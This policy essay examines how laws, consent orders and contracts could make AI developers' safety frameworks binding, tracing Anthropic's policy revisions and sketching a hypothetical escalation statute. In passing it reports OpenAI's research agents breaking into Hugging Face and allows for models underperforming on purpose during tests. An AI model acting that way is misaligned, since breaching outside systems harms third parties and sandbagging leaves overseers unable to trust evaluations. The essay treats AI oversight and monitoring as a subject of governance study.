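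State officials can bargain for better promises. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its 2025 restructuring, which left its nonprofit foundation in control of a for-profit public benefit corporation. Delaware set out its conditions in a statement of no objection, and California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

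The foundation also keeps its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices in development and deployment. The committee can require mitigations, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This power to be stricter than the company's written policy goes further than anything in the state framework laws. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the corporation's.

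The agreements specify who may stop a release but not the conditions under which they must. They also allow the two boards to overlap, so people who could halt a release may share responsibility for the business that wants it. The strongest power they spell out applies to releases, but an automated researcher can work without being released. An attorney general could probably go to court if OpenAI ignored the committee or stripped it of its powers, but would have little to enforce if the committee simply approved everything. The title page of California's November complaint doesn't mention the 2025 agreement.

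An attorney general could ask for a modest addition. Whenever OpenAI couldn't rule out a Critical capability, the committee would have ten days to decide in writing whether training and internal use could continue, and would send its decision to both states.

### Vague promises, changing policies and unwilling courts

Companies often argue, sometimes correctly, that their safety statements are aspirational. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard investors brought after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code. The court reasoned that such codes express aspirations. A developer that says it is committed to safety would probably get the same protection.

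Courts give specific descriptions less leeway than vague ones. In 2024, a federal judge let the SEC pursue the software company SolarWinds over a web page describing its password and access controls, but dismissed claims based on vaguer statements. The SEC dropped the case the next year, before trial. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* describes another case, in which a judge let customers proceed with a claim that Anthropic's advertising misled them about how much use they would get from its top plans. A court can also check a developer's statement that monitors cover all its internal agents.

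Developers also reserve the right to change their frameworks. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) points to a clause in Anthropic's policy at the time that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. Such a clause can excuse a later change in policy, but it doesn't excuse a false description of current safeguards. Reserving the right to change its framework also didn't help xAI much when it released a model that exceeded the company's own dishonesty limit, because it hadn't changed the limit first.

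The strongest of the three objections is that courts rarely order a company to run a safeguard. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a "reasonable" data-security programme. The order didn't identify particular acts to perform or stop, so a judge could not have enforced it fairly. An order to maintain "robust" safeguards for automated research would have the same defect.

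### Making the promise specific

A consent order is a settlement in which a company accepts duties that an agency or court can then enforce. Because the company makes a new promise, no one has to argue over whether the original was binding. A company can also accept enforceable duties through a procurement clause, in exchange for payment. Either tool can replace loose wording with terms a judge can apply, as in these invented examples.

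| Loose promise | Version for an order or contract |
| --- | --- |
| "Robust monitoring" of research agents | The company logs every action its internal agents take with tools. Each quarter, an outside assessor plants 300 violations, and the company must fix and retest the monitor if it misses any. |
| "Appropriate safeguards" before internal use | No more than 50 employees may use the model until a named officer certifies that each listed safeguard is running. |
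| Notice to "relevant government agencies" | The company notifies a named office within one day after its testers can't rule out a crossing, as defined in the framework version attached to the order. |

The attached version prevents the company from loosening its duties by editing its website. Breaches also become easier to prove, because the agency no longer has to show that anyone was misled, only that the company didn't do what the order required.

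Consent orders also have drawbacks. An agency needs a credible case before a company will settle, so the first order usually follows a failure, and it binds only that company. An order that lasts 20 years could still require a particular monitor long after the models had learned to evade it. The order should therefore let the agency and company update the technical tests without weakening the required result.

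Separate orders are also legally safer than a private pact among developers. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports an antitrust suit alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Whatever the suit's merits, a company that slows down under a government order has a better defense against such a claim than one that slows down by agreement with its rivals.

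### Acting before harm

| Route | Before harm? | Possible use on the ladder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FTC deception | Yes, if the company misdescribed a safeguard | An order for reporting, outside assessment and specific safeguards |
| State consumer law | Yes, if a court grants an injunction | The same, or a temporary halt in an urgent case |
| Securities law | The SEC can act, but investors need a loss | Deterring false statements that a model is below a threshold |
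| Government contracts | Yes, from the day the clause takes effect | Early notice and evaluator access |
| Negligence | Rarely | Compensation, and pressure to keep safeguards running |
| Customer contracts and reliance | Rarely | Very little |
| Agreements with attorneys general | Yes, if they contain a clear duty | Review of a suspected crossing, or a halt |

Government contracts are the best place to start, because officials can write the clause before anything goes wrong and don't need a new statute. The clause should cover the developer's internal models as well as the one the government is buying. But a developer can avoid the clause by refusing the contract, so it can't be the only basis for an escalation rung.

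Lawsuits are slower. California sued about four months after the Hugging Face incident, which was quick for such a case, but OpenAI took less time to suspect, declare and release a Critical model. More importantly, a lawsuit requires wrongdoing. A developer that told the truth, kept every promise and then doubled the pace of AI research might have violated none of these laws, so a government would still need a statute to move that developer up the ladder.

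General law could nevertheless make the lowest rung more reliable. Lying to a federal agency about something important is already a crime, usually punishable by up to five years in prison. If a named officer had to tell an agency each quarter whether the company could rule out a threshold crossing, that officer would have a personal reason to answer carefully.

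## Limiting a developer's power to rewrite its framework

A law that binds a developer to its safety framework achieves little if the developer can rewrite the framework whenever a promise becomes hard to keep. The most important rewrite so far took effect on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels. This commitment implies that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The sentence containing it does not appear in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic also moved its most demanding security standard, roughly level 4 on RAND's scale, from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the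 industry.

In return, Anthropic added two kinds of document. In a risk report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks it should continue. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it lists public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic says one of the first goals was to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder" of policies that scale with risk.

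### Anthropic's reasons and the objections to them

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field.

Anthropic had also expected its thresholds to be clearer than they were. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic had hoped that governments would help with the hardest safeguards by the time it needed them, but the federal government turned towards competitiveness instead. RAND considers its highest security level "currently not possible" and expects that a company would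 need help from the national security community to reach it. The pressure to deny dangerous capabilities, which Karnofsky described, was another reason.

Anthropic could have kept its old commitment in name by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected that option. A regulator is better off with an openly weakened policy than with one that looks strict but whose definitions require little.

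GovAI reacted negatively at first and became more positive on a closer reading. Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard already in place, and it would disclose more about its internal models in the risk reports than any other company did. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. GovAI also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. It suggested promises that Anthropic could have kept regardless of what its competitors did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys a model above a certain capability level. Neither would have reduced Anthropic's lead much, so the collective action argument doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

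Other critics care more about broken trust. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous, and asks how much the company had benefited from people believing them. Karnofsky replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He concedes that it was easy to get a different impression. A commenter on the same post recalls Anthropic employees telling him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

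Karnofsky is right about the text, and the critics have a fair complaint about how people at Anthropic presented it. A legislator or job applicant who heard "commitment" would not have expected that the company could withdraw it on its own.

Later events complicate both positions. In November, nine months after removing the implied pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported a delay in training. Anthropic evidently didn't need a written promise to hold back. But it can resume whenever it likes, and Amodei only hopes to formalise such steps over time.

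### Nine versions in three years

The February rewrite was one of many changes that Anthropic records in a dated list. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds the July revision to the list.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | First AI research threshold; time between full evaluations extended from three months to six |
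| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | AI research threshold split into two levels |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Full rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified; Anthropic states that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, may request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
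| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons rewritten |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

The four revisions after version 3.0 came an average of about 34 days apart. Several strengthened the policy. Version 3.2 gave people outside management more control over reviews, and version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose, at a high level, when it has redacted a public risk report.

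Some changes came very close to the moment when the old text mattered:

- **May 2025.** Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first applied the standard to a model. The standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to get dangerous biological help through a jailbreak than by stealing a model.
- **February 2026.** Crossing Anthropic's lower AI research threshold would have obliged it to write a case showing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. The rewrite removed both the threshold and the obligation, 14 days after Anthropic conceded that a crossing was getting harder to rule out.
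- **July 2026.** Anthropic revised its AI research threshold a week before 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of that date were low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

None of this proves that Anthropic moved a threshold to avoid crossing it. In February it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model anyway. In the July case, according to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.97, just below the required doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

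Outsiders can't tell whether the July rewrite changed the result of the assessment. A statute could fix this by requiring a developer that changes a threshold to report its next two assessments under both the old and the new wording. Companies do something similar when they change an accounting method and restate last year's figures. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) already has a section on changes to the policy, so a second assessment would be a modest addition.

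### Clauses that depend on competitors

A developer may be able to weaken its safeguards without rewriting its framework, because the framework may already allow it to do less if a competitor does less.

Anthropic's clause has changed the most. According to GovAI, the 2023 version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second, broader version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then also try hard to persuade the US government to regulate. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts with lower safeguards and promises stronger ones only under certain conditions.

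| Company | When competitors affect its safeguards | Limits on the clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | It needs a strong safety case only if it has a clear lead or if all competitors with comparable models can make one | It must also make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but need not delay development to do so |
| OpenAI | It may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully and stay more protective than the competitor |
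| Google DeepMind | It may make its adoption of the framework's measures depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | No detailed procedure |

OpenAI's clause is the easiest to supervise because it requires a public announcement. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gives outsiders the least to check. The company argues, much as Anthropic does, that some measures do society little good unless every developer with similar models adopts them.

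Anthropic's second condition is hard to meet because it fails if even one competitor is careless. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety case, there would be only a 41% chance that all four could. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them, and competitors don't normally let each other inspect their safeguards.

These clauses address a real problem, but each company decides when its own clause applies. Under an escalation ladder, a developer that wanted relief could apply to the agency and name the competitor it was worried about. The agency could require the competitor to strengthen its safeguards instead of letting the applicant weaken its own. It couldn't do that with a foreign developer outside its jurisdiction, so it might sometimes have to grant relief, preferably for a few months at a time.

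### Two documents at one company

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for the law, which Anthropic calls its Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI calls its Frontier Governance Framework. Keeping this document separate affects who controls changes to a developer's other safety promises. Anthropic had already published its compliance framework when, in February, it made the biggest change any developer has made to its safety promises. SB 53's rules on modifying a framework therefore seem not to have covered that change, though Anthropic still published its reasons for it.

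What each company promises for a dangerously capable model shows the difference.

| Company | In the voluntary policy | In the legal document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | At Critical, it halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | It doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient mitigations |
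| Anthropic | At its AI research threshold, it keeps central logs of critical AI development, tests its models' behaviour systematically and publishes risk reports | It sorts risks into tiers but, by Gallagher's account, promises no binding mitigations |

OpenAI's legal document comes closest to promising a halt where it says that a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that OpenAI wouldn't approve further development otherwise, but a court might not stop a training run based on an implication alone.

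A natural explanation is that companies promise less once a promise has legal force. OpenAI says instead that the documents have different purposes: the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, while the legal document covers only specific regulatory duties. Anthropic likewise says in a footnote to version 3.0 that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents.

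OpenAI's explanation accounts for some of the differences. OpenAI's legal document is broader in places, since it covers smaller disasters and adds harmful manipulation. It also has no clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards because of a competitor, though a company avoiding legal commitments would be expected to include one. Anthropic's February rewrite weakened a voluntary policy that SB 53 probably didn't make binding, so fear of that law is an unlikely reason for the change.

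Different purposes don't explain why the detailed safeguards are missing, because SB 53 asks developers to describe their mitigations and OpenAI had a much more specific description available. The missing-tier dispute shows how useful vaguer wording can be to a company. Most likely, the law led companies to write a second document, and their lawyers then had good reason to keep precise promises out of it.

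A legislature could treat every policy a company publishes on the same risks as part of its legal framework, but companies might then publish less. A milder rule would let companies keep two documents but require the legal one to list each safeguard that appears only in the voluntary policy and explain why it was left out. If the same precise promises were still missing a year later and the explanations were weak, there would be much stronger evidence that companies are avoiding legally binding commitments.

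### What the law allows now

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also review the framework at least once a year. New York's amended law has the same 30-day rule. Neither state requires the developer to get approval or wait before relying on the change.

Thirty days is a long time at the current pace of model releases. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. If a developer on the same schedule loosened its legal framework on the day of the warning, it wouldn't have to publish the change until three days after the release.

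The EU's Code of Practice lets regulators see framework changes sooner. A company that follows the Code must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of any update within five business days of confirming it, and must keep a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Under the Code, the framework should also stay at the state of the art. Officials can therefore object to a weaker version, but the company doesn't need their approval before changing the framework.

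The companies' own procedures partly fill the gap. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, which is stricter than California's rule. OpenAI presents material updates of its legal document to the Safety and Security Committee for oversight and publishes its reasons within 30 days. Directors may stop a careless change but are unlikely to stop one the company badly needs for commercial reasons.

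### Freezing the version in force

The simplest control is to freeze a developer's framework when the developer enters a rung. The developer must then keep at least the safeguards it had promised at that moment until it leaves the rung or the agency accepts a replacement. If Anthropic's November declaration had put the company on rung 3, the frozen text would have been version 3.4.

A developer could avoid such a freeze by changing the text shortly before declaring. The freeze should therefore also preserve any stricter safeguard or threshold that was in force during a preceding period of perhaps 90 days. That period should run back from the first date on which the developer couldn't rule out a crossing, rather than from the declaration. Counted back from Anthropic's declaration on 10 November, a 90-day period would miss the July revision, which was 125 days old by then. Counted back from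 15 July, the date METR examined, it would include both the May and July revisions.

Freezing a weak framework keeps its weak commitments in place, so a freeze can't replace minimum standards set by the state. It can also keep an outdated tool in use, as a long consent order can. The law should therefore require the developer to preserve what a safeguard does, such as detecting unauthorised actions by research agents, but let it replace the tool with one that works at least as well.

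### Approval for changes that weaken a plan

American nuclear law has a more complete system. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.54(q), the operator of a nuclear plant may change its emergency plan without permission only if its analysis shows that the change doesn't reduce the plan's effectiveness and that the plan still meets the legal standards. The operator must keep the analysis and, within 30 days after the change takes effect, send a summary to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If the change would reduce the plan's effectiveness, the operator must first apply for a licence amendment.

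The rule defines a reduction in a plan's effectiveness by what the operator could do in an emergency. Shortening the plan might not reduce its effectiveness, but removing the staff who notify local authorities would. SB 53 also uses a 30-day deadline, but it lets a developer handle even the most serious weakening of its framework roughly as a nuclear operator may handle a harmless edit.

Anthropic already applies a softer version of this test to itself. In version 3.0 of its framework, it says that any lasting changes it makes to the safeguards described in a risk report should come with a strong attempt to ensure that the changes don't significantly increase risk. Under a nuclear-style rule, Anthropic would have to put its analysis of the changes in writing, and a regulator could reject it.

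Some real changes would be hard to classify as tightening or loosening. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Version 3.3 tightened the threshold by extending it to weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But it also loosened the threshold by requiring that the model be able to substitute for scarce, world-class experts, which looks harder to meet than significant help.

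A regulator could ask the developer for a realistic example of a model that would have met the old threshold but not the new one. If the developer can describe one, the change is at least partly a loosening and needs approval. The statute would also have to protect promises about future capabilities, as the nuclear rule protects plans for an accident that hasn't happened. GovAI is right that Anthropic kept its existing protections in the February rewrite, so a rule limited to safeguards already in use would have allowed the whole rewrite.

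Nuclear emergency plans must meet detailed federal standards, which help officials judge the effect of a change. AI has no equivalent yet, so two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a new monitor is as good as the old one. Developers would also be the first to classify their own changes and would have a reason to call most of them harmless, so an agency would need to sample their analyses and penalise careless ones.

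### Tightening freely and loosening slowly

A developer should be able to strengthen its framework immediately, without permission. Loosening it should take longer, and the requirements can depend on the rung. On rung 1, 60 days' public notice may be enough. From rung 2 upwards, where the danger may be close, the developer should need approval.

Requiring notice for every change would work badly. If Anthropic had needed to give 60 days' notice each time, versions 3.1 and 3.2 would both still have been pending when it announced version 3.3. The requirement would also have delayed the new powers for its Trust, which no regulator had any reason to slow down.

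Restrictions on loosening a framework also make companies more cautious about what they promise. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and has a 20% chance of proving useless. If getting permission to drop it would take 18 months, the restriction adds $3 million to the promise's expected cost. If the agency had to decide within 60 days, the restriction would add only about $330,000. Restrictions could therefore discourage good promises when the regulator is slow, but would have little effect with a short deadline.

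If the agency misses its deadline, the old safeguard should stay in force. The agency should get one extension, after which the developer should have the right to go to court. Automatic approval would reward developers for submitting difficult applications when the agency was busiest.

### Why some changes should be easy

The early versions of Anthropic's policy show what can go wrong with rigid rules. The first version called for evaluations every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late, partly because its teams were improving how they drew out the model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed tests. The policy also called for tests that left a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic found it couldn't make confident predictions about such a buffer with its methods.

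Both changes loosened the policy, but they were probably sensible. A regulator that blocked them would have got more tests of lower quality and a number that nobody could calculate reliably. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, its models were essentially chat interfaces. They now use computers and carry out long tasks, so the same tests are unlikely to still be the right ones.

GovAI argues that the industry shouldn't settle on one approach too early, and prefers an honest revision to a commitment that a company won't follow. Both points are persuasive, but they are better arguments for letting developers correct a poor test quickly than for letting a developer decide alone, as it nears a threshold, that the required safeguard is too expensive. Requiring outside approval with a short deadline would allow quick corrections while leaving the decision about the safeguard to someone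 outside the company.

Anthropic's way of changing its roadmap is a good model for minor revisions. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. For example, it shows that Anthropic set a target of 1 January 2027 for matching the combined ability of all its outside bug hunters to find jailbreaks, and reported meeting it on 6 October 2026. Readers can check the result against the original goal instead of a later, easier version. A statute could require the same kind of archive for every threshold and safeguard.

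### Changing a promise after people have relied on it

Consumer law already restricts some retroactive changes. Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, told customers that it wouldn't sell or rent their personal information without consent. It then rented out information that included children's ages and sex, and later rewrote its privacy policy to permit this. In 2004, the FTC alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. Gateway settled, giving up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreeing not to apply future material changes to existing data without customers' express consent.

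In 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of customers' data could be unfair or deceptive. By the same reasoning, a developer that sells a year's access by promising a specific safeguard shouldn't be able to drop it in the second month and point to an updated web page as justification.

The Gateway precedent is weaker for AI research automation. Gateway's customers had handed over data under a particular promise, so the FTC could identify who had relied on it and what the company owed them. A promise to pause future training protects the public at large rather than particular customers. The case also ended in a settlement, which doesn't bind courts. Anthropic announced its February rewrite and kept the protections it was already using, so Gateway would offer little basis for a case against Anthropic. The precedent would be more useful against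 a developer that quietly edited its framework and applied the weaker text to a model customers had already bought.

### Adopting a company's text "as amended"

A statute that binds companies to a private document and its author's later changes also raises a problem under American law. Courts limit how far a legislature may hand its power to private parties, a principle called private nondelegation.

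In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised system in which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission made the decisions. The Court upheld a similar arrangement in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where a private company helped run a telephone subsidy fund but the federal agency kept control.

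A framework-compliance law is fairly safe from this objection, because each developer writes rules only for itself. The design in which one company's declaration moves all comparable developers is more vulnerable. If Anthropic loosened or tightened its own threshold, it would change when its competitors had to admit evaluators. The agency should therefore decide whether a declaration justifies moving the others, and have the power to refuse.

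State constitutions can be stricter. Pennsylvania once required doctors to assess injured workers under "the most recent edition" of an American Medical Association guide. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the state's Supreme Court struck down the provision because it let a private group change the law by publishing a new edition. The legislature fixed the provision the next year by naming a specific edition.

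An escalation ladder can use the same fix. The agency's order would name the version of the framework it adopts, for example "version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026", and a later version would become binding only when the agency adopted it. Developers could still follow stricter safeguards in the meantime.

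## Worked example of one rung from first warning to enforcement

Freezing a framework only helps if the rest of the statute supports it. The ten provisions below form one complete link for rung 3 of the illustrative ladder, where promised safeguards become legal duties. The provisions are hypothetical and no legislature has proposed them. The companies, dates and sums in the three test cases are also invented. Many of the figures are close to what a real developer, evaluator or state has already achieved, which suggests they are feasible.

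### The ten provisions

1. Covered developers. The rung applies to any company that spent more than $100 million on computing power for AI in the past year, whatever it earned. A revenue test would miss a company that automates its research and sells little.
2. Indicator. A developer meets the threshold when its algorithms become three times as efficient within six months, counting methods it uses only internally, or when it meets its own AI research threshold, if that happens sooner. The agency presumes that automation is the cause if AI agents do at least three days' work for each day its human researchers work. In Anthropic's example, threefold is a normal gain for a whole year, so this is a doubled pace, and leaving out computing power keeps a large purchase of chips from looking like faster research.
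3. Declaration. The developer must notify the agency within one day after its testing staff see a 2.3-fold gain in six months (about 1.5 times the normal pace) or otherwise can't rule out the threshold. A missing assessment of a new frontier model counts as a notice. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra a day after reaching them, so one day is achievable.
4. Evidence. Within ten days of the notice, the developer hands over test results, training logs, chip purchases and staff objections. If a model may have underperformed on purpose, the developer must report the highest plausible score, because OpenAI already allows for a "conservative upper bound" in that situation.
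5. Outside check. An evaluator chosen by the agency gets access on day 2 and reports by day 20 how likely it is that the developer has met the threshold. If the answer is 50% or more, the agency orders the developer onto rung 3 by day 25. Until the agency decides, the developer can't expand its internal use of the model. The evaluator needs about as long as a real one took to test GPT-6.2 Astra.
6. Binding safeguards. The order makes compulsory every safeguard the developer has promised for this threshold in any published framework. Security for model weights is due within 3 days and everything else within 30. OpenAI restarted its largest training run under new requirements 21 days after its August warning, so 30 days is demanding but realistic.
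7. State minimum. Whatever its framework promises, the developer must cut training off from the internet, be able to stop a research model within 60 seconds, monitor every research agent that uses tools, and test a model's alignment before using it internally. OpenAI has announced or adopted versions of all four.
8. Version freeze. The order names the framework version it enforces. It also preserves any stricter safeguard that was in force at any time from 90 days before the test result that required the notice until the order, unless the agency approves a replacement that works at least as well. California gives developers 30 days to publish a change, so a much shorter period could end before officials had seen the new text.
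9. Penalty. A late notice costs 3% of worldwide annual revenue plus 0.12% for each day of delay, with no upper limit. Each missing safeguard costs 0.12% a day. An honest mistake costs a tenth as much, and a developer that gave notice on time owes nothing for disagreeing with the evaluator. The daily charge has to exceed what a company saves by waiting, even if its chance of being caught is only one in four.
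10. Appeal. The developer has 10 days to appeal, and a court with technical advisers has another 30 to decide. The safeguards stay in force meanwhile, because otherwise a company could profit from an appeal it expected to lose.

The agent-work ratio in the indicator comes from OpenAI. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents did three days' work for every day its human researchers did. A company could change that ratio by redefining a day's work, so the ratio only creates a presumption about the cause and can't put a company on the rung by itself.

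SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a useful timetable for the outside check. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, delivered preliminary findings four days after getting access and its final report after 18 days. It found that an early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help evading screening, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one. Research automation may take longer to assess. The agency could borrow its independence rules from Anthropic, which bars reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there.

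The 60-second limit leaves some room for companies slower than OpenAI. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order and trains its frontier models without an internet connection, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The monitoring and alignment rules follow the Astra measures in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Legislators would probably try to weaken the provisions on coverage and fines first. New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that spent at least $100 million on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that an amendment replaced this with a $500 million revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum fines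 from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. An analysis for the California Legislature records a similar cut in SB 53, from $10 million to $1 million.

### The timetable for three companies

Suppose the law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each earn $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day. Rung 3 costs each of them $10 million a day in lost sales and running costs, including monitoring. If monitoring adds 20%, the overhead OpenAI reported, a company that spends $5 million a day running research agents would pay about $1 million a day more.

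| Step | Days after notice | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing staff have results | −1 | 1 September | 3 October | 3 November |
| Developer notifies the agency | 0 | 2 September | 4 October | 4 November |
| Evaluator gets access | 2 | 4 September | 6 October | 6 November |
| Evidence due | 10 | 12 September | 14 October | 14 November |
| Evaluator reports | 20 | 22 September | 24 October | 24 November |
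| Agency issues its order | 25 | 27 September | 29 October | 29 November |
| All safeguards running | 55 | 27 October | 28 November | 29 December |

### Alder declares early

Alder's algorithms have become 2.6 times as efficient in six months, short of the threefold gain in the statute. But Alder's own threshold, like Anthropic's, counts progress the company expects, and its planners expect the pace to double by winter, so Alder declares that threshold met. The evaluator considers the forecast reasonable and puts the probability at 60%, and the agency issues its order.

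Alder has promised strong security for its model weights and "appropriate" supervision of its research agents. The security promise becomes binding on 30 September. A judge would struggle to enforce "appropriate" supervision, so the useful duties for supervising research agents come from the state minimum.

If Alder had kept quiet for 60 days, it would have saved $600 million. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, its expected fine would have been about $931 million. By the declaration formula, honesty is cheaper even if Alder would lose nothing else by being caught. The fine has no upper limit because a cap of 10% of revenue would make concealment profitable after 91 days.

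### Birch says it is just short

Birch measures a 2.8-fold gain. Dividing the logarithm of that gain by the logarithm of a normal six-month gain (the square root of three, or about 1.73) gives a pace of 1.87 times normal. That is high enough to require a notice but below the threshold. Birch files the notice on time, with its conclusion that it hasn't crossed the threshold.

The evaluator finds that Birch left out a training method its agents discovered in August, because no released model uses it yet. With the method included, the gain is 3.2-fold and the pace is 2.12 times normal. The evaluator puts the probability of a crossing at 70%, and the agency moves Birch to rung 3. Birch must now keep the promises in its framework to log everything its research agents do and to delay its next large training run until an outside reviewer has examined its safety case.

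OpenAI faced a similar dispute in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It had been treating GPT-5.6 as High for cyber risk. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether it counted as Critical. Research automation has received even less outside scrutiny. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that GPT-5.5's system card named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risk but none for self-improvement.

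Birch appeals on 8 November, and the court has until 8 December to rule. Following the order for those 40 days costs Birch $400 million. If an appeal suspended the order, even a hopeless one could save Birch that amount, minus its legal fees.

But Birch may be right. The evaluator estimates a 30% chance that it hasn't crossed the threshold, so the expected cost of wrongly restricting it is $120 million. Better evaluators would reduce this problem but not remove it. If the true gain is exactly threefold, a 10% measurement error in either direction could put the calculated pace anywhere from 1.81 to 2.17 times normal. A sensible concession would be to let the court lift the hold on training early but keep the monitoring, which costs much less.

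### Cedar weakens its framework

Cedar accepts that it has crossed the threshold. Its framework says that at this point it will stop its largest training run until an outside assessor has tested its monitoring. On 15 November, two weeks before the agency's order, Cedar's board changes "will stop" to "will consider stopping".

The version freeze preserves the strictest safeguards in force between 5 August and 29 November, so the agency enforces the old promise despite the edit. To avoid this, Cedar would have needed to make the change by 4 August, three months before its tests showed a problem. If it had a good reason for the edit, such as a better way to test the monitoring, it could ask the agency to approve the change.

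If the assessor needs three weeks, waiting costs Cedar at most $210 million, while continuing the run would incur about $920 million in daily fines. Cedar could hardly hide its largest training run from an evaluator who already has access to its logs.

### Removing one provision at a time

| Provision removed | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside check | Still enters rung 3 | Stays on rung 2 | Still enters rung 3 |
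| State minimum | Secures its weights but has no clear duty to supervise its agents | Keeps its own promises | Keeps its old promises |
| Version freeze | No change | No change | Continues its largest training run |

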